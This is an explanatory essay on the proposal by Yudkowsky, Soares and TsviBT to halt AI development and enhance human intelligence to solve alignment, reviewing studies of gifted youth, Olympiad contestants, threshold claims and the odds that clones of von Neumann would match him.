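# Does Raising Human Intelligence Produce Better Alignment Research and Wisdom?

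## What is the claim that smarter humans could solve AI alignment?

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. It gets harder as the systems get more capable. Developers today find many of an AI system's faults by watching what it does, and then try to train them out. Once a system is more capable than the people watching it, they may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good, and a bad enough failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Alignment research is work on this problem, while capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer.

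Some people in AI safety think that nobody now alive can solve AI alignment, at least in the time available. They propose that governments first halt or greatly slow the development of the most powerful AI, possibly for decades. Scientists would use that time to make some people more intelligent than anyone in history, and those people would work out how to align AI. The second step is usually called human intelligence amplification, a term that covers any method of making living people, or people yet to be born, more intelligent than they would otherwise have been.

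The best-known advocates of this claim are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many AI researchers hope to have AI systems do the alignment research for them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers have failed to solve would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. If alignment has to be solved by something smarter than today's researchers, they would prefer enhanced humans, whom they consider "pre-aligned" because they would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else.

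They think today's scientists are too slow, and too often wrong when they feel sure they have solved a problem this hard, as the alchemists were about turning lead into gold. They suggest that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might learn to notice when their own confidence is unjustified.

### Intelligence, IQ and the standard deviation

General intelligence is the ability shared across many kinds of reasoning tasks. Psychologists infer it from the fact that people who do well on vocabulary questions also tend to do well on arithmetic, shape puzzles and repeating digits backwards. IQ is a test score that estimates this ability, scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, or at +2 SD.

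Rarity climbs much faster than the score does. On an exact bell curve, in a world of 8 billion people, the numbers come out roughly like this:

| Position | IQ | How rare | Expected number of people alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 250,000 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| +7 SD | 205 | 1 in 800 billion | most likely none |

The IQs in the bottom rows are calculated, not measured. Test makers calibrate their scores on samples of a few thousand people, which usually include nobody at +4 SD, so no ordinary test can tell an IQ of 190 from one of 175. The scale also ranks people without measuring how much intelligence they have. An IQ of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 100, and we can only guess what a person at +7 SD could do.

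An IQ test takes an hour or two and consists of short problems with known answers. A research problem may take years, and the researcher has to choose it, notice when an approach is failing and decide when a result is real. IQ tests also mostly don't measure knowledge, persistence, honesty or concern for other people.

In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), a post for people seeking research grants, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on amplification and writes online as TsviBT, lists wisdom, strategic ability, empathy and sanity among the capacities worth raising. For most practical purposes TsviBT still aims at IQ, because it is much easier to measure and therefore to increase. This matters because selection increases whatever trait is measured, and increases other traits only as far as they correlate with it.

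### Ways of raising intelligence

The genetic routes start from a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. In embryo selection, parents who conceive by IVF have a clinic score several embryos and implant the one with the best prediction. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage for their children. Choosing among a handful of embryos can shift IQ only modestly, so people who want large gains look to editing many variants at once or to repeated rounds of selection among cells in the laboratory. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to these methods is giving an engineered cell the right epigenome, the chemical state that controls which genes are active, which it needs to grow into a healthy baby. Editing the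 brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (TsviBT, 2024) optimistically puts the maximum gain at 2 or 3 standard deviations. Brain interfaces use electrodes to link a brain to a computer, to another brain or to distant parts of itself. TsviBT estimates that current implants offer fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect would probably need over a million. Brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running a simulation of it, which programmers could then speed up or improve. It worries TsviBT more than the other routes because a half-successful emulation might hand AI developers a major advance, and because the simulated mind might not keep human values.

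### How the proposal developed

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that such an AI would also be more moral than people. He came to think this completely wrong, as MIRI (2024) recounts in its *Mission and Strategy Update*, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment instead. The present proposal again places some trust in greater intelligence, but only in minds that start out human.

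In March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce a new AI model. If free to write any law, Yudkowsky might have allowed a single exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. The exception was meant to help enhance human intelligence, an approach Yudkowsky described that spring as one of several long shots.

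MIRI's 2024 strategy put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its main aim was an international agreement to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time" (*April 2024 Newsletter*). The strategy mentions human enhancement only in footnotes. According to one footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky, two of MIRI's leading figures, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability and should leave the problem to enhanced people. Their colleagues have varying amounts of hope for technical work done now. Enhancement was therefore the two men's plan for the halt rather than that of the institute as a whole.

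TsviBT's overview of methods, from the same year, contains the most ambitious version of the claim. Its target is many people with cognitive capability seven standard deviations above the mean. TsviBT argues that getting safely through the creation of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of what people can do, will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population could not solve within a few decades. TsviBT does not aim higher because every further change to the process that makes human beings adds risk.

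Yudkowsky and Soares took the idea to a wider public in September 2025. They mention it in one late chapter of their book and leave the details to the supplement. There they argue that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, because even people well past Einstein's level probably could not solve alignment under the pressure of a race. They envision many enhanced researchers working for years or decades. On another page of the supplement, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they invite biotech researchers, funders and policymakers to get in touch. They add that even if enhanced researchers fail to solve alignment, they may still be better than other people at devising treaties and policies that keep dangerous AI from being built.

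In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives to work on humanity's long-term survival, announced a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". It set aside an estimated $2–4 million, about a tenth of what it expected to distribute that year, and planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November. TsviBT is one of the advisers who recommend grants in the round.

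The Fund's organisers, however, want smarter humans for a different reason. They hope enhancement will let people keep pace with AI, economically and otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected that hope in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, which compares an enhanced human racing a superintelligence to a cyborg horse, built with 1908 technology, racing a Model T. They want enhanced humans to solve alignment, and they think the halt has to come first so that the problem doesn't change while people work on it.

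### Who believes it, and how strongly

A long halt followed by enhancement is a minority view even among people who worry about AI. Scott Alexander (2025), who is in the majority, writes in *Book Review* that most of them are "looking for least-bad incremental solutions". They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race and study how AI systems form goals. Not all supporters of enhancement reached their view independently. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) gives "Yudkowsky says so" as the first reason for believing that amplifying human intelligence lowers the risk from AI, and adds that almost everyone else whose thinking on the subject seems somewhat trustworthy is also in favour. A count of supporters therefore overstates how many separate lines of thought led to the idea.

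Even advocates of enhancement are unsure that it would work. Yudkowsky and Soares call it the most promising of many things humanity might try after a shutdown, but say its success is very uncertain. They are more confident that it deserves more investment than it gets. In 2024, TsviBT wrote of a conviction that enhancement is the only way forward for humanity. Asked about this in 2026, TsviBT replied that alignment is probably extremely difficult and that more brainpower would give people a relatively better chance, "though maybe not a high chance". These statements are compatible, since someone can think a plan is the only one available and still expect it to fail.

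### The links in the argument

"Smarter people could solve alignment" sounds like one claim, but it rests on several that could be true or false separately. Advocates argue for some of them openly. When critics object that the world is short of wisdom and good values rather than cleverness, for instance, TsviBT answers that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. To the worry that many of the new geniuses would go and build dangerous AI, part of TsviBT's answer is that good outcomes take more and better ideas than bad ones do, so that extra brainpower helps the good side more. Other links get less attention, such as the step from high scores on a test to good research. The fallback plan, in which enhanced people only design better treaties, could do without some of the links. The full plan needs all six:

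1. More intelligent people do more and better science, and this stays true among people who are already very able.
2. Alignment research is work of the kind that higher intelligence improves.
3. More intelligent people fool themselves less, so that when they believe they have a solution, they more often have one.
4. More intelligent people are wiser and reason better about values, including the question of what an AI system should be aligned to.
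5. Raising someone's intelligence on purpose has the effects one would expect from comparing people who differ in intelligence naturally.
6. The gains go to safety more than to danger, even though some of the people who receive them will work on AI capabilities.

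## Do more intelligent people produce more and better science?

In the general population, people with higher intelligence scores report somewhat more scientific achievement, but the link is weak. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found a correlation of 0.19, which means that intelligence scores account for about 4% of the differences in achievement between people. The analysis relied mainly on a questionnaire in which people report their own achievements, and it left out samples of gifted students.

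The proposal to solve alignment with smarter people depends on whether extra intelligence still helps people who already have a lot of it. Scientists are much brighter than average, and the enhanced researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would be brighter than any of them. Psychologists have mostly studied this question by testing very able children and following up decades later to see what they had done.

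### Children who took the SAT at twelve

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish the top 1% of children from the top 0.01%, because both groups get nearly every question right. So Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam meant for students four or five years older. It had a mathematics section and a verbal section, each scored up to 800. Few of the children had formally studied algebra, so they had to reason through questions that older students answer partly from what they learned in class.

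A child usually had to score in the top 3% on a school test before sitting the SAT. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes three cohorts selected this way. The first has about 2,200 children in the top 1%, the second about 800 in the top 0.5%, and the third about 500 in the top 1 in 10,000, who scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal section. The top 1% covers IQs from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the entire IQ range.

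By age 33, about 25% of the first cohort, more than 30% of the second and more than 50% of the third had a doctorate (a PhD or a degree in medicine or law). Nearly all of the increase among men came from mathematics, engineering, computing and the physical sciences. The share of men with a doctorate in those fields rose from 5.6% in the first cohort to 28% among the third cohort's top scorers in mathematics. The combined share for biology, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities stayed at around 12%.

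Some of that rise could have other causes, since Stanley's team tested the third cohort about a decade after the first and drew it from the whole country rather than mainly from Maryland. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, avoided this problem by comparing children within the same cohort. They followed 1,975 people, all in the top 1%, from age 13 to 33. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the mathematics section and the bottom quarter 455. By age 33, the top quarter had more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents, and more tenured (permanent) posts at the fifty highest-ranked American universities.

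Differences in credentials don't seem to fully explain why high scorers produce more patents and scientific publications. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared people with the same level of degree, using 1,586 participants, again all in the top 1%, and more than 25 years of follow-up. Among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their mathematics score at age 13, and the same was true for master's and doctoral graduates. According to *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), the pattern also holds after accounting for the quality of the university each person attended.

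These comparisons don't separate being a better scientist from being more likely to become one. A child who is very good at mathematics is more likely to go into engineering, where people file patents, than into law. The project also ran fast-paced courses for its participants, and the highest-scoring children may have had the most encouragement. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who direct the study, co-wrote nearly every analysis of it. Still, the basic result is hard to explain away. Two hours of testing at age 12 separated people whom most schools would have treated as equally gifted, and their careers differed in the direction the scores predicted.

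### One in ten thousand

The most selective group is the closest available preview of enhanced researchers. *Top 1 in 10,000*, by Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), first followed up 320 of its members after ten years, when they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?*, by Harrison Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, followed up the same people at age 38. Matthew Makel and colleagues then studied 259 people who had met the same standard through a separate talent search at Duke University. Nearly everyone in both groups had an estimated IQ of 160 or more.

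| Accomplishment | Johns Hopkins search (320 people) | Duke search (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-10 university | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |

In the general population, under 2% of adults have a doctorate and about 1% have a patent. For people who scored in the top 0.01%, a fairer comparison is with those in the top 1%. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, tracked 1,650 people in the top 1% for about four decades, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. The top 0.01% were at best about twice as likely to hold such a post, but they were also more than ten years younger at the time of the count, so the real gap is probably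 larger. Even so, most people with an estimated IQ of 160 do not become research scientists.

Many highly intelligent people work outside science. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 380 people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability, at around age 33, and compared them with 586 people who, ten years earlier, had been students at the best American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. The two groups were about equally likely to be on the tenure track at a top-50 university, which is impressive given that researchers had picked the first group by a single test score before age 13. But 26.6% of the former graduate students had a patent, against 19.0% of those who had qualified on the mathematics section, and salaries of $250,000 or more went almost entirely to the test-selected group. One of the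 320 accounted for 500 musical productions, and the Duke group includes a professional poker player.

Output is also extremely uneven within the group. Seven of the 320 had received more than three quarters of the group's grant money, and three had made almost 44% of its software contributions. The mathematician Terence Tao and the economist Susan Athey belong to the top 1 in 10,000 cohort, and averages describe people like them poorly. Lubinski (2026) lists a paper in preparation on how "intellectually prodigious individuals" benefit their communities.

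### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Two economists who had no part in the talent searches studied contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each year, countries send up to six high-school students each to the contest, where they attempt six hard problems worth seven points apiece. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and looked up their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics, along with the field's main honours. All the contestants had already passed national selection.

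Small differences in score still predicted later results. After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate, which 22% of the group earned. They also had roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Points on the harder problems predicted later results more strongly than points on the easier ones.

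These figures reflect both whether participants stayed in mathematics and how well they did there, because a participant who went into physics or banking counts as having produced little or no mathematics. To measure success within the field, Agarwal and Gaule compared medallists who had earned a mathematics doctorate with other mathematicians. The medallists published more than other graduates, including those from the ten best departments, and the gap was much wider for the top honours. A gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as a graduate of a top-10 programme. That multiple is based on very few people, since only 145 gold medallists had doctorates and only about nine participants (0.2%) have won a Fields Medal, but it would take an enormous error to eliminate the gap.

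Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of an Olympiad score is due to innate ability rather than practice. They found that participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants with the same score from rich countries. On the figures above, that is about the difference associated with 13 Olympiad points, which is more than a standard deviation. Worse universities and less money at home may explain much of the gap, but Agarwal and Gaule could not determine the cause. Contestants from poorer countries may also have trained harder for the contest, or cared less about mathematics for its own sake. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gap would raise the participants' total publications by 10% and their citations by 17%. A more recent paper, *Finding Young Einsteins*, considers Olympiads as a way to discover talent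 in science and engineering more broadly.

The history of women's doctorates is clearer evidence that careers depend on more than ability. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began following about 1,500 very high-IQ children around 1920. Lubinski and colleagues report that 27% of the boys and 4% of the girls eventually earned doctorates. Among the precocious youth whom Stanley's team tested in the 1970s, 28% of the boys and 24% of the girls did. Both samples came from roughly the top 1%, so greater ability explains little of the sixfold rise among women.

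### Who leads among the best graduate students?

The strongest-looking evidence against the importance of extra ability comes from the same Vanderbilt team. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) followed 714 students who in 1992 were in their first or second year of a STEM graduate programme ranked among the top fifteen in the United States in its field. Twenty-five years later, McCabe and colleagues searched public records for those who had become leaders. A person could qualify, for example, by holding tenure at a major research university or by having at least 20 patents, 75 publications or $2.75 million in federal research grants. They found 152 leaders, about a fifth of the group.

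The leaders had scored about the same as the others on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the usual test for entry to graduate school. On the quantitative section, male leaders had averaged 757 and other men 746, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Female leaders had averaged 733 and other women 735. The leaders' earlier education was also similar to the others'.

The leaders did differ from their classmates in how they wanted to live. In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and other men 49.4, while female leaders worked 51.9 and other women 46.0. Success may have caused some of this difference, since running a laboratory adds work. But some differences were already there in graduate school, where the women who became leaders spent about 58 hours a week on research and study, against 51 for the other women, and the men who became leaders spent less time on leisure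 than the other men. Leaders of both sexes had also described themselves as more self-confident and dominant, and the male leaders cared more about theoretical questions than their male classmates did. McCabe and colleagues made a great many comparisons, so a few of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but the difference in working hours is among the largest.

The GRE could not measure differences in quantitative ability among the top scorers, because about 30% of the men got the highest possible quantitative score, 800. A future Fields medallist and an excellent engineer could get the same score, so the results don't establish that past a certain point drive matters and intelligence doesn't.

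A second problem, called restriction of range, affects almost every study of successful people. A correlation shrinks when researchers study only a narrow band of people. Suppose that IQ correlates 0.5 with scientific output across the whole population. A person's expected output is then half as many standard deviations from average as their IQ is. Everything else that affects output (interest, energy, training, luck) adds a spread of 0.87 standard deviations, because 0.5² + 0.87² = 1.

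Now keep only the top 1% by IQ. On a bell curve, most of them sit just above the cutoff, and the standard deviation of their IQs is about 4.7 points instead of 15, or 0.31 of what it was. Differences in IQ now produce a spread in output of only 0.5 × 0.31, or 0.16, while everything else still produces 0.87. The correlation becomes:

0.16 ÷ √(0.16² + 0.87²) ≈ 0.18

Intelligence has the same effect on output within this group as before, with 15 more IQ points still raising expected output by half a standard deviation. But IQ now accounts for only about 3% of the variation in their output, down from 25%, and a study of a hundred such people would fail to detect the correlation more than half the time.

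Science has many groups like this. Agarwal and Gaule mention reports that physicists with doctorates have an average IQ of around 140. Admissions committees also look for commitment and past work, so a student who gets in with a lower test score probably has more of something else. Ability and drive can therefore be negatively correlated among admitted students, which makes each seem to matter less than it does.

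Restriction of range could hide a real effect of ability among elite scientists, but it is not evidence that the effect exists. With 714 people and a harder test, McCabe and colleagues might well have detected a correlation of 0.18. Their study is good evidence that drive and interests matter, but almost no evidence about whether ability does. The finding about drive and interests still complicates the enhancement plan. If great science takes ability, stamina and a strong interest in the subject all at once, then raising ability helps most in people who already have the other two.

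### Terman's missing laureates and the threshold at 120

The best-known story about the limits of IQ comes from Terman's study. None of the children he selected won a Nobel Prize, but two he tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics. An essay in *Nautilus* cites Alvarez's success and argues that intelligence did not determine which of Terman's subjects succeeded.

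Two people are too few to support a strong conclusion. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's search through about 168,000 candidates, allowing for errors in the test and for a link between IQ and winning a Nobel. The simulated samples usually contained no laureates, even when IQ mattered. A rough calculation shows why. If each child in Terman's sample, which was about 0.9% of the candidates, had been twenty times as likely to win as each child outside it, the sample would still have held only about 15% of the future winners. With two winners in all, the chance that Terman missed both would have been around 70%. Warne and colleagues conclude that predicting eminence of this kind takes several measures, not all of them cognitive.

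Terman may also have used the wrong test. Lubinski and Benbow point out that his IQ test was highly verbal, and they think a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both physicists. Even modern talent searches miss about half of the children in the top 1% for spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating objects in the mind. In one part of the precocious youth study, 563 participants took spatial tests as well as the SAT. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Lubinski and Benbow report that SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variation in which kind of creative work they had done, and spatial scores explained a further 7.5%. Raising scores on a mostly verbal test would therefore be a slightly misdirected way to produce better physicists.

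The threshold hypothesis is the idea that IQ stops mattering above some level. The blog post *New Yorker: Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* attributes a popular version, in which the level is 120, to the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. In 2005, 79 researchers and university administrators made a similar claim in a letter in the journal *Science*, saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores go on to more successful scientific careers.

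Lubinski and Benbow answer that earlier studies had no chance of finding such evidence. A fair test needs an exam hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, accomplishments rare enough that most able people lack them, and many years of follow-up. The precocious youth study meets all four conditions, and its participants well above the cutoff for the top 1% did better than those just above it. Since that cutoff is an IQ of about 137, a general threshold at 120 cannot be right. Wai and Brown reach a similar conclusion from research on creativity as a whole. Several of the studies that seem to support a threshold are small and disagree about where it lies, while several larger ones find none. Even J. P. Guilford, the psychologist who popularized the idea, could not confirm it.

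The evidence is consistent with a weaker claim, that intelligence is necessary for major creative achievement but far from sufficient. People with below-average reasoning in childhood seldom go on to such achievement, and plenty of people with excellent reasoning don't either.

Each extra IQ point may not be worth the same all the way up, even though there is no threshold at 120. The comparisons between quarters of the top 1% are too coarse to show whether the benefit is growing or tailing off. Some children in the top 1 in 10,000 got everything right on the SAT at age 12, so even that test cannot rank them. TsviBT's target is an IQ of 205, but much above 160 the only evidence comes from individual cases.

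### What patents and citations leave out

Most of this research counts patents, which show that someone made a new invention; publications, which show that a few reviewers found the work acceptable; or citations, which show how often other researchers mentioned it. These are reasonable signs of productivity, and tenure at a leading university adds the opinion of senior people in the field. None of these measures shows whether the person was working on the right problem. If a whole field has settled on an approach that will never work, its members can still publish, cite one another and get promoted.

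Choosing problems, dropping bad ideas and knowing when a result is real are a large part of research judgment, and an Olympiad tests little of this. Agarwal and Gaule note that contestants know each problem has a solution, and that they work alone for a few hours without books. Mathematical research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. The mathematician Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, avoided contest-style problems when teaching because so many were "artificial and required some clever tricks", and thought serious students would lose nothing by ignoring the Olympiad.

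The honours in Agarwal and Gaule's data come closer to measuring how well a person chooses problems. Mathematicians do not give Fields Medals for long lists of minor results, and Olympiad medallists stand out most on such honours. This suggests that whatever the Olympiad measures also helps with the parts of research it doesn't test. But a mathematician can become famous by proving something that colleagues have wanted proved for decades, in which case other people chose the problem. Others can also check a finished proof. In fields where nobody agrees on which questions matter or what would count as an answer, researchers get much less help from colleagues in choosing a problem, and no study described here measures how much intelligence helps with that choice.

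## What would more people like John von Neumann add?

Advocates of enhancement often argue from the example of individual geniuses, most commonly John von Neumann, who grew up in Budapest, moved to the United States and died in 1957 at 53. In pure mathematics, he gave set theory a new system of axioms and, with Francis Murray, founded the study of what are now called von Neumann algebras. He developed the standard mathematical framework for quantum mechanics. He proved the first general theorem of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and with Oskar Morgenstern wrote the book that brought it into economics. During the Second World War, he helped design the implosion mechanism of the plutonium bomb. In 1945 he wrote a report on the design of an electronic computer, and most later computers have followed that design. Very few scientists have done first-rate work in so many fields,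 but his political judgment is less widely admired.

If a handful of people like von Neumann do much of the deepest work in each generation, a field can easily go decades without one, and ten more would be an enormous increase. Adding ordinary researchers could not make up the difference, since more people don't help if each of them misses the same idea. Nobody knows how to make an aligned AGI, or how to persuade nearly everyone to leave AGI alone for a century, and TsviBT attributes both failures to a lack of such ideas. Trial and error won't supply them if the first serious mistake kills everyone, so people would have to work out the theory beforehand.

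The argument is stronger because IQ follows a bell curve, so a modest rise in the average multiplies the number of people at the extreme. About 1 person in 3.5 million has an IQ of 175 or more. Suppose a programme raised the IQs of a million children by 15 points. The 32 or so who would have had an IQ of at least 160 would now have one of at least 175. Without the programme, the group would most likely have had no children at that level.

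### Ten more of one researcher

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions in a group chat, later published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He called most alignment research fake, pointless or predictable, and doubted that more money would help because he thought it mainly bought more low-quality work. He thought the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but said hardly anyone else was trying to come up with foundational ideas, and that "if we had another 10 of him, something might go right."

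The 2021 forum post *Taking Clones Seriously* imagines ten clones each of Christiano and von Neumann, and one or two of E. T. Jaynes, a physicist known for work on probability. It proposes only that a large charitable funder find out what cloning would cost and how much it might achieve, and does not recommend cloning anyone. Readers pointed out several obstacles. Cloning requires an intact cell nucleus, which rules out von Neumann. Nobody has cloned a human being, and attempts with other primates mostly fail. The clones would also need twenty years or more to grow up, and some might then work on AI capabilities.

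The post also changed the wish slightly. Yudkowsky valued Christiano for attempting a kind of work that other able people avoid. Attempting it has at least as much to do with taste and nerve as with IQ, so having more people with von Neumann's intelligence would not necessarily mean having more people who attempt it.

### How close would a clone come to the original?

Identical twins are natural clones, so their IQ scores show how similar two people with the same genes turn out to be. Suppose that the scores of adult twins correlate at 0.8, which is at the high end of the estimates that readers of the post quoted. Suppose also that von Neumann was at +5 SD. One commenter picked that figure and called it arbitrary. The calculation then takes three steps:

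- The clone's expected score is 0.8 × 5 = +4.0 SD.
- The spread of clones around that score is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 SD.
- To match the original, a clone has to beat the expected score by 1.0 SD, which is 1.0 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times the spread.

If the clones' IQs followed a bell curve, about 5% of them would do that. The average clone would have an IQ of 160 rather than von Neumann's 175, because anyone with a score that extreme has probably had good luck, in brain development for instance, as well as good genes, and a clone would inherit only the genes.

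The commenter got a more encouraging answer, with an expected score of +4.47 SD and a 12% chance of a match. The calculation assumed a heritability of 80%, meaning that genes account for 80% of the variation in scores. The square root of 0.8 is 0.89, which is the correlation between people's genes and their scores, and 0.89 × 5 gives 4.47. This treats +5 SD as the level of von Neumann's genes, when it was the assumed level of his score. Estimating his genes from his score means multiplying by 0.89, and predicting the clone's score from those genes means multiplying by 0.89 again. Together, the two steps multiply 5 by 0.8, so the expected score is +4.0 SD. The commenter had just written that scores should fall 20% of the way back to the average, which also gives 4.0.

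Some estimates of heritability are much lower than 80%, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Calculation | Expected clone | Spread | Chance of matching +5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin correlation of 0.8 | +4.0 SD | 0.6 SD | 5% |
| Twin correlation of 0.6 | +3.0 SD | 0.8 SD | 0.6% |
| The commenter's version | +4.47 SD | 0.45 SD | 12% |

A clone's 5% chance of reaching +5 SD is about 170,000 times better than a random baby's, which is 1 in 3.5 million. But the ten von Neumanns in the post would have only about a 39% chance of including even one as intelligent as the original. The average clone would be at +4 SD, a level that 1 in 31,600 people reach. About 250,000 such people are already alive, roughly 10,000 of them in the United States.

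### Is genius a rare combination of traits?

If von Neumann was at +5 SD, about 2,300 people alive today are as intelligent as he was, but there are plainly not 2,300 scientists with his record. He may have been further out than +5 SD, or most of the 2,300 may not work in science. His record may also have required several unusual traits at once, including intelligence.

The commenter who worked out the odds leaned towards the last explanation, and called IQ "the consolation prize", which people try to reproduce because they can measure it. Researchers who have studied eminent people generally conclude that motivation and personality explain much of what IQ does not. The study of elite graduate students fits this view, since the later leaders stood out for their working hours rather than their test scores.

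Adding a second trait changes the estimate a lot. If von Neumann was at +5 SD in intelligence and +3 SD in drive, and the two are unrelated, only about three people alive would equal him in both, which is closer to how rare such scientists seem to be. Twins are less alike in personality than in IQ. If their drive correlates at 0.5, a clone would have about a 4% chance of matching him in drive and about a 1 in 500 chance of matching him in both. These inputs are guesses, but with similar numbers, probably none of ten clones would match him in both.

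The commenter also raised a more specific hypothesis, called emergenesis, that some traits depend on a particular configuration of genes and largely disappear when part of it is missing. Because parents and children share only part of the configuration, this would explain why exceptional achievement runs only weakly in families even if genes matter a great deal to it. It would also favour cloning over the other genetic methods, since a clone, like an identical twin, shares the whole configuration. A polygenic score only adds up the effects of separate genetic variants, so it cannot capture the effect of a combination.

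Some evidence about personality supports this hypothesis. Identical twins are often quite similar in personality, yet the common genetic variants that researchers have measured sometimes predict almost none of it. However, large studies of IQ and most other easily measured traits find little sign that combinations of genes matter. The hypothesis is still a plausible guess, but the commenter, who also cites those studies, doubts that anyone can test it on genius itself because so few eminent people have identical twins.

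Genius could also come from a rare combination of traits without any unusual genetics, in which case raising intelligence alone would still help. Suppose great work requires someone to be in the top 1% for ability, for drive and for interest in the subject, and that the three are unrelated. One person in a million qualifies. If enhancement raised the ability of 100,000 people to the top 1% and changed nothing else about them, one in 10,000 of them would qualify, so the group would contain about ten such people where it would otherwise probably have had none. The other 99,990 would be very clever but would not do great science. Under this hypothesis, enhancement works but needs large numbers of people, and a few dozen enhanced children would probably include no one who qualifies.

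### Budapest

Von Neumann was one of several outstanding scientists from Budapest. He, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller were born there to Jewish families between 1898 and 1908, and all four later worked on the American atomic bomb project. Von Neumann and Wigner were a year apart at the same secondary school. Its mathematics teacher, László Rátz, recognized von Neumann's ability and arranged for university mathematicians to tutor him.

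Genes change too slowly to explain such a cluster, but laws, schools and incomes changed much faster. Hungary gave Jews equal civil rights in 1867, and within two generations many Jewish families had the money and ambition to educate their sons extremely well. Much of the ability must have been there before, without the opportunity. Upbringing doesn't explain everything, though, since thousands of other boys had similar schooling. When asked why Hungary had produced so many geniuses, Wigner, himself a Nobel laureate, is often said to have replied that von Neumann was the only one.

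A clone would miss all of this unless someone arranged a substitute, which ordinary schools often don't. One reader of *Taking Clones Seriously* cites a study of 60 exceptionally gifted Australian children, 33 of whom had not been allowed to skip a grade. The children who skipped two or more grades did much better. Parents who let a child skip grades may differ in other ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of schooling. Still, a child with von Neumann's genes could spend ten years bored at school.

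### How much of science depends on a few people?

How much another von Neumann would matter also depends on how much science owes to such people. Scientific output is unequal. Alfred Lotka observed in 1926 that the number of authors who publish *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every hundred who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. Derek de Solla Price later suggested that half of a field's papers come from about the square root of its authors, or 10 people out of 100. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) draws on both men in describing publications, funding and citations as extremely skewed, and adds that only a tiny minority of scientists advance science through their published work.

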